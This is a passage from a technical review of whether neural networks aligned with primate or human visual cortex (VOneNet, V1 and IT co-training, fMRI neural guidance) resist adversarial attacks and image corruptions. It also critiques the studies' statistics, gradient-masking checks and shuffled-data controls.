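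Hoak and colleagues call the best single benchmarks strong predictors, but the colour scale of their published chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for just 16% of the variance. In the later version, they computed 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three budgets). If none of the benchmarks were related to robustness, about 16 of these correlations would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. With about 120 models, a correlation of 0.18 passes that test, but a standard correction for 315 tests raises the threshold to about 0.34. The largest correlations probably meet this threshold, but many of the smaller ones would not.

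The benchmarks also overlap, so scores on several related ones may rise or fall together by chance. Ahlert and colleagues found that V4 benchmarks agree more with one another than with other metrics, and so do IT benchmarks.

### Predicting V4 responses to unfamiliar images

Besides adversarial attacks, robustness can be tested with unfamiliar kinds of images. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, tested whether networks that recognise such images better also predict neurons better. They used V4 recordings from three macaques that had viewed 640 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds, plus abstract patterns synthesised to drive particular neurons. For 38 networks, they fitted the mapping on object images alone, then tested it on held-out object images and on the synthetic patterns. The correlation between predicted and measured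 responses ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on the object images, but only from 0.35 to 0.61 on the synthetic patterns.

For the 33 networks that could classify images, Ren and Bashivan compared these scores with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, unusually difficult photographs, and photographs with common corruptions such as fog and blur. None of the five accuracies correlated significantly with neural predictivity in V4 on either set of images, so a higher score did not reliably indicate that a model would cope better with corrupted images or unfamiliar styles.

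Accuracy under PGD correlated with V4 predictivity on the object images, mainly when the attack was small. It did not correlate with predictivity on the synthetic images, even though the five networks that best predicted responses to those images had all undergone adversarial training. This could be because predictivity does not keep rising as adversarial training gets stronger. Among versions of ResNet-50 trained with different perturbation budgets, predictivity was highest at intermediate budgets and fell at larger ones, so the most robust versions were not the best predictors. This would weaken any overall correlation.

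Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, found a more positive result using human fMRI and 70 ImageNet networks. They measured how far each network's accuracy on unfamiliar images exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Networks that did better than expected when textures changed were also more similar to V1 and V2. For V4 and IT, similarity was associated with robustness only when people had viewed synthetic images in the scanner. Correcting for ordinary accuracy may explain why this study found links that Ren and Bashivan did not, but the conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so their strength is unclear.

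### Which way the causation runs

Comparing versions of one architecture gives better evidence about causation than comparing unrelated models. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency*, compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with and without adversarial training, using recordings from 166 macaque V1 neurons. Both adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the ordinary versions did. This is good evidence that adversarial training makes a network a better predictor of V1, but it doesn't show that making a network more like V1 would make it robust. Testing that would require changing the network's similarity to V1 and then attacking it.

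Predictivity rose as the ℓ2 budget used in training grew to about 0.5, then levelled off. The V1 score may therefore distinguish ordinary networks from slightly robust ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two robust networks can withstand larger attacks.

Kong and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to fine detail is part of the explanation. They used striped patches to find the spatial frequency (fineness of stripe) that each network unit responded to most. Many units in ordinary networks responded most to very fine stripes, but few V1 neurons do. Adversarial training brought the distribution of these frequencies closer to V1's, though only slightly in ResNet-18. An attacker has fewer ways to change a network's output with tiny alterations if the network responds less to fine detail.

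This can't be the whole explanation. Across 40 networks, accuracy under attack correlated at 0.772 with V1 predictivity and at 0.544 with a score for how V1-like the preferred frequencies were. The frequency score correlated at 0.663 with V1 predictivity. From these figures one can calculate the correlation that remains between robustness and V1 predictivity after removing what each shares with the frequency score:

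$$\frac{0.772 - 0.544 \times 0.663}{\sqrt{(1-0.544^2)(1-0.663^2)}} \approx 0.65$$

Most of the relationship remains, at least if the frequency score is a reasonable measure of the preferences.

Kong and colleagues also examined how a layer's activity is spread over its principal components. In V1, the variance of the *n*th component falls roughly as *n*^(−α), with α close to 1. Theory suggests that when α is below 1, tiny changes to an image can produce very large changes in the response. Adversarial training generally raised α within pairs of networks that shared an architecture, although α stayed well below 1. But across all 40 networks, α correlated only weakly with robustness (0.36), and not significantly (0.16) when they used ridge regression to choose the most V1-like layer. Comparing across models can evidently miss an effect that is clear within pairs.

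Training can also improve a network's fit to V1 responses without making all of its properties more V1-like. Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler (2023), in *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, adversarially trained networks that already contained several features of early vision. The networks then predicted V1 responses much better, but their tuning properties, such as orientation and spatial-frequency preferences, matched V1 less well overall.

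In later areas, the benefit depends on the test. Adversarial training did not bring networks closer to monkey V4 and IT as measured by decision variable correlation. But *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a robust and a standard ResNet that predicted IT responses to natural images similarly well. The researchers used each network to alter images to raise or lower a neuron's response, and the images made with the robust network controlled the neurons much better.

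*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) helps explain how predictivity can miss such a difference. It compares models that predict human brain responses equally well and finds the small image changes that affect each model most. These changes had almost nothing in common across standard networks, but robust networks shared more of them. Ordinary benchmarks don't test the small changes that attackers exploit.

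### Why correlations across models can mislead

A high correlation can arise even if V1 predictivity says nothing about robustness among networks trained in the same way. Suppose a proportion *p* of the models have undergone adversarial training, which raises both V1 predictivity and robust accuracy by *d* standard deviations, and that the two measures are otherwise unrelated. Across all the models, their correlation is

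$$r = \frac{p(1-p)d^2}{1+p(1-p)d^2}$$

In Kong and colleagues' comparison, 14 of the 40 networks had some form of robust training, so *p* = 0.35. With *d* = 3, the correlation would be 0.67, not far below the 0.77 they found. Dapello and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 in V1 among the 27 networks left after excluding the adversarially trained ones, which is evidence that adversarial training doesn't fully explain the relationship there. Other factors, such as architecture or data augmentation, could still produce the correlation among those 27.

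Ordinary accuracy is another possible shared cause of brain alignment and robustness, since it correlates with brain alignment in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. A tiny attack leaves many correct answers intact, so accuracy under such an attack partly reflects ordinary accuracy. This may be why, in Hoak and colleagues' survey, the engineering average explained about twice as much variance as the neural average at the smallest attack budget, and why both became less informative as the budget grew.

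Many of the models are also closely related. Twelve of Ren and Bashivan's 38 networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Treating such networks as independent makes a correlation look more certain than it is, because a quirk of one architecture or training recipe can count many times.

Hoak and colleagues also plotted the models so that those with similar benchmark results lay close together. The robust models formed a tight cluster while the others were scattered. The researchers infer from this that specific kinds of alignment lead to robustness. But models trained in similar ways would cluster even if the training caused both their robustness and their benchmark results.

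The attacks in these studies were mostly very small. A limit of 0.25/255 is a quarter of one brightness step, and ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the image would round away most of the change. Dapello and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.82 with limits four times larger, but at that size the networks without adversarial training differed much less in accuracy. The correlation may therefore largely reflect the gap between the three adversarially trained networks and the rest.

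## Building primary visual cortex into a network or training on recordings from it

Some researchers have tested whether V1-like processing makes a network robust by putting a fixed, hand-built model of V1 at the front of the network. Others have used neural co-training, in which a network learns to match neural recordings while learning its ordinary task.

### VOneNet

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet after finding that networks with higher V1 scores resisted small adversarial attacks better. They replaced the first block of an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a model of V1 with filters, two types of cell, and noise.

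The filters are Gabor functions, which look like striped patches that fade out towards the edges:

$$G(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{u'^2}{2\sigma_u^2} - \frac{v'^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f u' + \phi)$$

Here *u*′ and *v*′ are pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's orientation, *f* sets how fine the stripes are, the two σs set the size and shape of the patch, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. The researchers drew the orientations, stripe frequencies, sizes and shapes at random from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkey V1, and they kept the filters fixed during training.

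Each of the 56 × 56 positions in the image has 256 simple cells and 256 complex cells. A simple cell applies one filter and sets negative outputs to zero. A complex cell squares and adds the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it tolerates small shifts as real complex cells do.

The last stage adds noise to imitate the trial-to-trial variation in a neuron's responses. In V1 the variance of the spike count is roughly equal to its mean, so the model turns a response *z* into

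$$r = z + \sqrt{z}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

with a fresh random ξ for every unit and every presentation. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match those of monkey neurons over 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 spikes. The noise on such a response has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57 spikes, so it is larger than the response itself. Later layers have to pool many units to recover the image. The noise stays on during both training and testing, and the rest of the network trains on ImageNet in the usual way.

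The V1 model explained 37.5% of the variance in the V1 recordings, more than any standard ImageNet network in the comparison and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. The team then compared a ResNet-50 that used this model as its front end against an ordinary ResNet-50 and two established defences.

| Network (all ResNet-50) | Clean images | Under attack | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
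| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained (ℓ∞, 4/255) | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Trained on adversarial noise and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The attack figures are averages over PGD attacks under three norms, each at a weaker and a stronger setting. The largest ℓ∞ budget was 1/255. VOneNet was nearly as accurate under these attacks as an adversarially trained network, lost much less accuracy on clean images, and required no attacks during training. AlexNet and CORnet-S also became more robust with the same front end.

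Dapello and colleagues summarise the result as an 18-point gain on attacks and corruptions together. Nearly all of it comes from the attacks, where accuracy rose by 34.7 points, compared with 1.2 points on corruptions.

### What each part contributes

The front end consists of separate parts, so the researchers could remove or alter each one, retrain the network, and measure the change in accuracy.

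| Change to the V1 model | Under attack | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not as in monkey V1 | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

The noise matters far more than anything else. Without it, VOneNet's accuracy under attack is 20.5%, only about 4 points above the ordinary network's. But the noise and the filters evidently work together, because when the team added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, robustness improved by less than half as much as with the full V1 model.

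The top row of the table is some evidence against the idea that resembling the brain is what helps. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, ignoring how common each setting is in monkeys, made no measurable difference under attack. Using many kinds of Gabor filters seems to help, but the monkey data on their proportions added little.

Neural predictivity also barely reflects the noise, which is the part of the model that matters most. VOneNets with and without noise had very similar V1 scores, as one would expect when the measure compares a model with responses averaged over many presentations. Two networks can therefore have nearly the same V1 score even though one is more than twice as accurate under attack.

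### Whether the noise only hides the gradient

Hoak and colleagues excluded seven networks from their survey, all of them VOneNets, because AutoAttack could not run on them. The researchers suspect that gradient masking had made these models look more robust than they are. The suspicion is reasonable, but AutoAttack's failure to run doesn't show whether the models are robust.

Noise makes a network harder to attack for a reason that may have little to do with how well it sees. The gradient that PGD follows depends partly on the random numbers drawn on that run. The next run draws new ones, so successive steps partly cancel, and a careless attacker may conclude that no damaging change exists. The proper target is the average loss over the noise, and the attacker can estimate its gradient by running the network *k* times at each step:

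$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(x+\delta, y; \xi)\big], \qquad \nabla_x \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(x+\delta, y; \xi_j)$$

The random error in this estimate shrinks as 1/√*k*, so ten runs cut it to about a third. AutoAttack has a version for random networks that averages in this way. Hoak and colleagues don't mention that version when describing their method.

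Dapello and colleagues averaged over ten runs at every PGD step. They also wrote the noise in the form given above, which separates the random draw from the image and lets the gradient pass through *z*. More PGD steps always did more damage, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew, which suggests that the gradients were informative.

They also trained a network with noise, then switched the noise off to attack and test it. Without noise, the network gives the same output every time for the same input, so random gradients can't be protecting it. It still kept more than half of the gain in robustness. Training with noise seems to make the later layers learn features that are less sensitive to small changes.

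These checks make masking less likely but do not rule it out, because gradients can be misleading even in a network with no noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end that is unrelated to the brain and lets gradients pass normally. After brief adversarial training with this front end attached, a combination of gradient attacks reduced one model's accuracy only from 95.2% to 92.4%. This robustness was mostly illusory, since attacks that bypassed the front end did much more damage and accuracy fell suspiciously slowly as the attack budget grew.

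The most direct retest of the V1 model is Su and Kempe's *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They put the model at the front of a small three-layer network and trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They attacked it with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, eight times the largest in the comparison with ResNet-50. They used PGD averaged over ten gradients and the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized networks. They also tried replacing the V1 filters with random filters, and with a wavelet scattering transform, a fixed set of mathematically defined filters not based on neural data.

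| Front end | Noise | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters | V1-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters | V1-like | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelets | Uniform, s.d. 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Every noisy network did better against AutoAttack than against PGD, although AutoAttack should be the harder test. Its averaging version evidently still handles noise poorly. Each attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate, which is 9.5% for the V1 model and 26.2% for adversarial training. An ordinary network scores zero at this budget, so Su and Kempe call the V1 model's robustness genuine but slight.

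On this evidence, masking doesn't explain all of VOneNet's robustness, but VOneNet nearly matches adversarial training only against very small attacks. The retest used one small network and one dataset of tiny images, so the exact figures may not carry over to ImageNet.

### Whether the noise has to resemble a neuron's

Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, examined how the noise protects a network. Because of the noise, one clean image produces a cloud of possible responses in the V1 model. The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish responses to a clean image from responses to attacked versions of it. For small attacks the classifier often failed, because the attacked responses fell inside the clean image's cloud. The network's later layers had learned to give the right answer anywhere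 in that cloud, so the attack changed little. As the attacks grew, the two clouds separated and the network's accuracy fell.

Adversarially trained networks achieve robustness by keeping the responses to slightly altered images close together from layer to layer, whereas VOneNets let them spread out. The VOneNet method can provide only limited protection. More noise hides larger attacks, but it also makes the noisy responses to different categories overlap, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

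A VOneNet with plain Gaussian noise, equally strong for every unit, did about as well on clean and attacked images as the original, whose noise imitates a neuron's. Noise also helped a speech recogniser whose front end imitates the cochlea, even when the researchers switched the noise off for the attack.

Su and Kempe found that replacing V1-like noise with uniform noise left their V1 model with almost no accuracy under PGD. This seems to contradict the finding about plain noise, but they didn't match the amounts of noise, so their result may reflect the amount rather than the resemblance to a neuron's noise. With their settings, the V1-like noise on a unit with response *z* has standard deviation √(0.35*z* + 0.07)/0.35, which is at least 0.76 for any positive response. The strongest uniform noise they tried with V1 filters was 0.35.

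Their wavelet network is stronger evidence against a special role for V1. It was about as accurate as the V1 model on clean images and twice as accurate under PGD attacks. Fixed filters followed by enough noise can evidently provide some robustness wherever the filters come from.

Other researchers have extended the biological front end. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), Baidya and colleagues combined several variants of the V1 model in one system, which withstood a wider range of attacks and corruptions. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), Piper, Oliveira and Marques added a model of the retina and the thalamic relay in front of the V1 model and left out the noise. The added stage adjusts for local brightness and contrast, and its filters respond to the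 difference between a small spot and its surroundings. Piper and colleagues trained the networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

| Front end | Relative gain on corruptions, ResNet-18 | Relative gain on corruptions, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina and thalamus | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The gains are relative to the same network without a front end. With both stages in place, accuracy on clean images fell by about 4% in relative terms. Piper and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. The V1 model's benefit depended heavily on the network behind it, while correcting for brightness and contrast helped both networks, which is plausible because many of the corruptions in the test alter brightness or contrast.

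### Co-training on mouse V1

A hand-built model contains only the properties of V1 that its designers know about. Training on recordings might also transfer properties that nobody has identified. Li, Brendel and colleagues tried this with calcium imaging of mouse V1 in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). They chose mice because genetic tools let researchers record about 8,000 neurons at once.

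The mice viewed 5,100 grey-scale ImageNet photographs for half a second each while free to run on a treadmill. The researchers showed 100 of the photographs ten times each and the other 5,000 once. A single response is very noisy and also depends on where the mouse is looking and whether it is running. So for each recording session the researchers trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict every neuron's response from the photograph, the position and size of the pupil, and the running speed. They used these predictions instead of the recorded responses in the rest of the procedure.

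They next gave each neuron a weight, which was larger if its responses were reliable across repeats and if the model predicted it well. If *r*ᵢ lists the weighted predictions for image *i*, and *r̄* is the average over images, the similarity of two images is

$$e_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\|r_i - \bar r\|}, \qquad S^{neural}_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

The similarity is 1 if the two images shift the population's response from its average in exactly the same direction, and −1 if they shift it in opposite directions. The 5,000 photographs give about 12.5 million pairs. On the 100 repeated photographs, similarities from the predictive model correlated at 0.73 with those from the repeated recordings, while similarities from single presentations correlated at 0.39. The team averaged the matrices from eight sessions to get the training target.

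Finally, they trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey-scale CIFAR-10 images and to reproduce the matrix:

$$L = L_{task} + \alpha L_{similarity}, \qquad L_{similarity} = \big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{CNN}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{neural}_{ij})\big]^2$$

The task loss is the ordinary classification loss, and α sets how much the neural target counts. The arctanh function stretches values near 1 and −1, so the loss penalizes confusing 0.90 with 0.95 about 50 times as much as confusing 0.10 with 0.15. The researchers calculated the network's own similarities at five layers and learned a weight for each layer during training. Nearly all the weight usually ended up on one early layer. The mice never saw the CIFAR-10 images, so each training step used a batch of images for classification and a separate batch of pairs for the neural target, which roughly doubled the training time.

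The team then added random noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, the co-trained network classified about 50% correctly and the ordinary one about 20%. Co-training reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. It also improved a larger network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Li and colleagues ran three comparisons to find out where the benefit came from. One network was trained on a shuffled version of the neural matrix, and another on similarities from a layer of VGG-19, an ordinary image classifier, which earlier work had found to be especially similar to V1. Both did better on noisy images than the ordinary network but worse than the one trained on the original neural matrix. A third network was trained on similarities taken directly from the recorded responses, and it improved much less than the network trained on the predictive model's output.

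For adversarial attacks, they searched for the smallest change that would make each network misclassify an image, and took the median over 1,000 images.

| Training target | Smallest change, ℓ∞ | Smallest change, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled neural similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Neural similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The neural target gave the best result under both norms. But the shuffled target gave about half the improvement or slightly more, even though it contained no information about which images the mouse's brain treats as similar. The improvement is also small in absolute terms. An attacker has to change pixels by about 0.87 of a brightness step instead of 0.64, whereas Li and colleagues report 0.029, or about 7.4 steps, for an adversarially trained network.

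Gradient masking is less of a worry here than with VOneNet, because the finished network contains no noise and the researchers used several kinds of attack. They also argue that masking is unlikely because attacks measured by the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm) worked equally well on all the networks. However, the caption to the same results lists ℓ0 among the norms on which the neural target helped, which weakens that argument.

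### Co-training on monkey V1

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used a primate and a wider set of image corruptions. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed about 24,000 photographs. Like Li and colleagues, they first trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, then used its predictions as the target. They could therefore generate predicted responses to every image in Tiny ImageNet, including those the monkeys had never seen.

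The main network, a version of VGG-19, then learned to classify those images while a readout from one of its early layers learned to predict the responses. The combined loss sets the balance between the two tasks automatically:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{class} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{neural} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n$$

Training adjusts the two σs along with the weights. A larger σ reduces its task's contribution to the loss, and the log terms penalize large σs so that training can't minimize the loss just by making both of them huge.

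The co-trained network was more accurate than the ordinary one on 9 of 14 common corruptions, although all its training images were clean. The gains were mainly on noise, blur and digital damage such as compression, with no overall gain on weather effects such as fog and snow. VOneNet's gains on corruptions followed the same pattern. A network trained on shuffled responses did no better than the ordinary one. Among the co-trained networks, those that predicted V1 better were also more robust, even after allowing for their accuracy on clean images. Reduced sensitivity to fine detail did not fully explain the benefit.

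Safarani and colleagues also tested whether responses to clean images can transfer robustness from one network to another. They trained the early layers of a network on corrupted images, fitted a readout from it to the V1 data, and used its predicted V1 responses to clean images as the target for a new network. The new network became nearly as robust as the first without seeing any corrupted images. The method can therefore transfer robustness even when the target responses come from an artificial network rather than a brain. The team did not test adversarial attacks.

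### When noise works as well as neurons

Doubts about whether the content of the recordings matters go back to *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (Federer, Xu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used recordings of 392 V1 neurons from three anaesthetised monkeys that had viewed 270 natural images. They trained CORnet-Z, a simpler relative of CORnet-S with one convolution for each brain area. The network learned to classify CIFAR-100 while its V1 layer learned to reproduce the pairwise similarities between the monkeys' responses to the images. The researchers applied the neural target only during the first 10 of 100 passes through the training data.

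The co-trained networks were modestly but consistently more accurate across architectures and training settings. They were also more robust when some training labels were wrong. But random numbers with the same statistics as the V1 responses improved performance too.

The researchers made their substitutes for the neural data in several ways. In one, they shuffled each neuron's responses separately, so that each neuron kept its range of firing rates but its responses no longer corresponded to particular images. In another, they replaced the responses to each image with 39 random numbers that had the mean (0.495) and standard deviation (0.582) of the real data. In a third, they raised the mean of these random numbers to 5.

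Random numbers might seem to contain nothing for a network to learn, but their mean and spread determine how similar the images should be on average. For long lists of independent random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{0.495^2}{0.495^2 + 0.582^2} \approx 0.42$$

A network that trains on this target learns to keep its responses to different images moderately far apart. If the mean were 5, the similarity would be 0.99, and the target would push the network to respond to all images almost identically. So a target with the same statistics as V1 constrains the network, even though it contains no information about what V1 neurons respond to. This effect is consistent with another of Federer and colleagues' observations, that units in the network's V1 layer varied more from image to image as the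 neural target was given more weight.

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used the same recordings and the same small network but matched the two more flexibly. In deep canonical correlation analysis (DCCA), one small network transforms the activations of the V1 layer, another transforms the neural responses, and training makes the two sets of outputs correlate as strongly as possible. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 47.4% to 52.3%. Shuffled recordings gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of the higher figure. Random numbers did about as well, whether they had V1's mean and spread or a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

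DCCA is flexible enough that the transforming networks may have memorised which random target went with which of the 956 images. To do that, they need a V1 layer that keeps the images distinguishable, which could help classification whatever the targets are. The benefit also nearly vanished in a stronger network, ResNet-50, which improved only from 68.1% to 68.6%, and heavier weighting of the neural target made it worse.

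The results under attack were more mixed. Against weak attacks, the network trained on real recordings was more robust than the one trained on shuffled recordings, and Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the detailed content of the recordings contributes to robustness. But against stronger attacks, the network trained on standard random numbers was more robust than the one trained on real recordings. They also used only the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step where PGD takes many. A single-step attack can't distinguish real robustness from gradient masking, so these results are weak evidence that the content matters.

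### What the controls can rule out

The finding that noise works as well as V1 data applies mainly to accuracy on ordinary images. Scrambling the recordings barely reduced the benefit there, which is strong evidence that it comes from having an extra target of roughly the right kind. For robustness to noise and other corruptions, Li and colleagues and Safarani and colleagues both found that real data clearly outperformed shuffled data. For adversarial robustness, about half of Li and colleagues' small gain survived the shuffle.

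A network trained on real recordings can also outperform one trained on shuffled recordings because the shuffled recordings do harm. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, trained CORnet-Z on recordings from V1 and two later areas together, using three different matching losses. With one loss, DCCA, shuffling the recordings greatly reduced accuracy on all 19 corruptions, but the correct recordings gave no significant improvement over a network trained without neural data. Shuffling made a smaller difference with the second loss and none with the third. A shuffled control should therefore be accompanied by a network trained without neural data, and its result may depend on the matching loss.

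Jain and colleagues also tested V1 alone, using DCCA and recordings from 166 neurons. They found no significant gain on any of the 19 corruptions after correcting for multiple comparisons. This seems to conflict with Safarani and colleagues' result, likely because Jain and colleagues trained on the recordings directly, without a predictive model to remove noise. Li and colleagues had also found that recorded responses gave much less robustness than predicted ones. The explanation remains uncertain because the studies differ in other ways too, including network size.

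If this explanation is right, it is still unclear why the predictive model helps. It may uncover structure in V1 that noise otherwise hides, as Li and colleagues believe. But the model is itself a small convolutional network, and in their study it was heavily regularised (its training discouraged complicated solutions). Its outputs may change unusually smoothly as an image changes, and a network that copies them could become more robust for that reason alone. Shuffling can't separate these possibilities, because it destroys the predictive model's contribution along with the brain's. A better control would be a target from an equally small and smooth network that had never been trained on neural recordings. The VGG target comes closest, but VGG-19 is a large, ordinary classifier that is itself easy to fool.

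## Training networks on recordings from higher visual areas

IT responses tolerate small shifts of an object or the eye much better than V1 responses, and they predict primates' object recognition very accurately. A network that learned to represent objects as IT does might therefore be harder to fool.

Recordings from later areas also constrain different layers of the network. Federer and colleagues' V1 recordings helped only when used to train early layers. When used to train middle or late layers, they made the network worse than one trained without neural data. IT recordings constrain the last layers before classification, and an attack succeeds only if it changes those layers' output.

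### Fine-tuning on monkey IT

The best-known test of this idea comes from Joel Dapello, who had also led the work on VOneNet. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, recorded from electrode arrays implanted in the IT cortex of six macaques. They took CORnet-S, already trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it, which means that they continued training it on a new goal. The network had to go on classifying objects correctly while its IT layer came to respond to images more as the monkeys' neurons did:

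$$L = L_{task} + \lambda L_{IT}, \qquad L_{IT} \text{ falls as } \mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) \text{ rises}$$

Here *X* contains the IT layer's activations for a batch of images, *Y* contains the neurons' responses to the same images, and λ sets the weight of the neural target. Training adjusted every layer, so earlier layers could also change to help the IT layer match the neurons.

CKA is a more demanding training target than regression. In the earlier example of two units with activations 10*a* and *b* and two neurons with responses *a* and 10*b*, regression already predicted the neurons perfectly, so a regression loss would not change the network. CKA was only 0.02. It would rise to 0.71 if training made the two units equally active (*a* and *b*), and to 1 if the second unit became ten times as active as the first. A CKA loss therefore pushes a layer to divide its activity among the same distinctions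 as the brain area, in the same proportions.

Dapello and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning under many conditions, producing models that varied in how closely they resembled IT. They measured this resemblance on monkeys whose recordings they had not used for training, and on two sets of images with different statistics. Testing on other monkeys matters because a network could fit the peculiarities of one sample of neurons without becoming more like IT in general.

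A model's similarity to IT correlated strongly with how well it agreed with people's behaviour on individual images. The more IT-like models were also more robust to adversarial attack. Dapello's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Towards an Artificial Visual System More Like the Primate Visual System*, covers the same work and describes this correlation as strong too.

This is better evidence about causation than the surveys of existing models, because the networks shared an architecture and the researchers themselves varied how IT-like they were. It isn't conclusive, since a training condition that produces a closer match to IT may also change the network in other ways. The PGD attacks were also very weak, with a budget of only 1/1020, a quarter of one brightness step. Better resistance to such attacks is only weak evidence of better resistance to larger ones, as VOneNet's results show.

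### Objects outside the recordings

The gains in robustness and human-like behaviour carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the neural training set. Jain and colleagues describe that set as artificially generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces. ImageNet has a thousand categories, and cameras in cars and factories will record objects that are not in any neural dataset.

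On one reading, the failure is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a modest amount of brain data will teach a network a generally safer way of seeing. The network seems to have learned something closer to knowledge about particular kinds of object than to principles that apply to any object.

The random-number results suggested that V1 recordings act only as a generic regulariser. Here, the benefit was confined to the trained categories, which counts against that explanation, because an extra target that smoothed the whole network should have improved robustness for all categories alike. But an extra target might smooth the network only around the images used with it, and those images showed only the trained categories. Fine-tuning a network on meaningless targets for the same images would show whether the benefit is still confined to those categories.

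Training on V1 recordings may also generalize more widely than training on IT recordings. Edges and textures occur in every image, so a network that processes them better should do better on any object. Recordings made with ten kinds of object will cover only some of the feature combinations that IT neurons respond to. If so, recordings from IT need to cover the most objects, even though its responses are the most tolerant. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

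### Guidance from seven human brain areas

Testing whether later visual areas provide better training data than earlier ones requires training the same network on several areas in turn, not just fine-tuning it on IT. Zhenan Shao and collaborators did this with human fMRI, using a method they call neural guidance. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the results over five training runs for each area.

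The recordings come from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The main analysis uses one participant, who had the most reliable responses and had viewed 9,841 different photographs, most of them three times. The researchers took seven areas: V1, V2, V4, and four later ones known as LO, VO, PHC and TO. For each area, they first trained a ResNet-18 to predict the voxel responses from the photograph:

$$\min_{\phi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|g_\phi(x_i) - y_i\|^2$$

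Here *x*ᵢ is a photograph, *y*ᵢ is the list of responses to it (compressed with PCA), and *g* is the predictor with weights φ. The researchers trained *g* on 8,859 photographs and checked its predictions on the other 982. They then froze it and used it as a substitute for the brain area.

The network they wanted to make robust was a second ResNet-18 with two outputs, one for the category and one for the brain response. Both outputs work from the same final features *z*:

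$$L = \ell\big(f_{task}(z),\, \mathrm{label}\big) + \alpha\, \|f_{neural}(z) - g_\phi(x)\|^2$$

The second term, weighted by α, penalises the network when its neural output differs from the predicted brain response to the same image. The researchers removed the neural output before any attack, so it could affect robustness only through its effect on the features the network had learned.

The training images came from 50 ImageNet categories, chosen because they resembled what the participant had seen in the scanner. The researchers attacked the trained networks with PGD at a range of ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack, single-step attacks under two norms, and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that moves an image just across the boundary between two categories.

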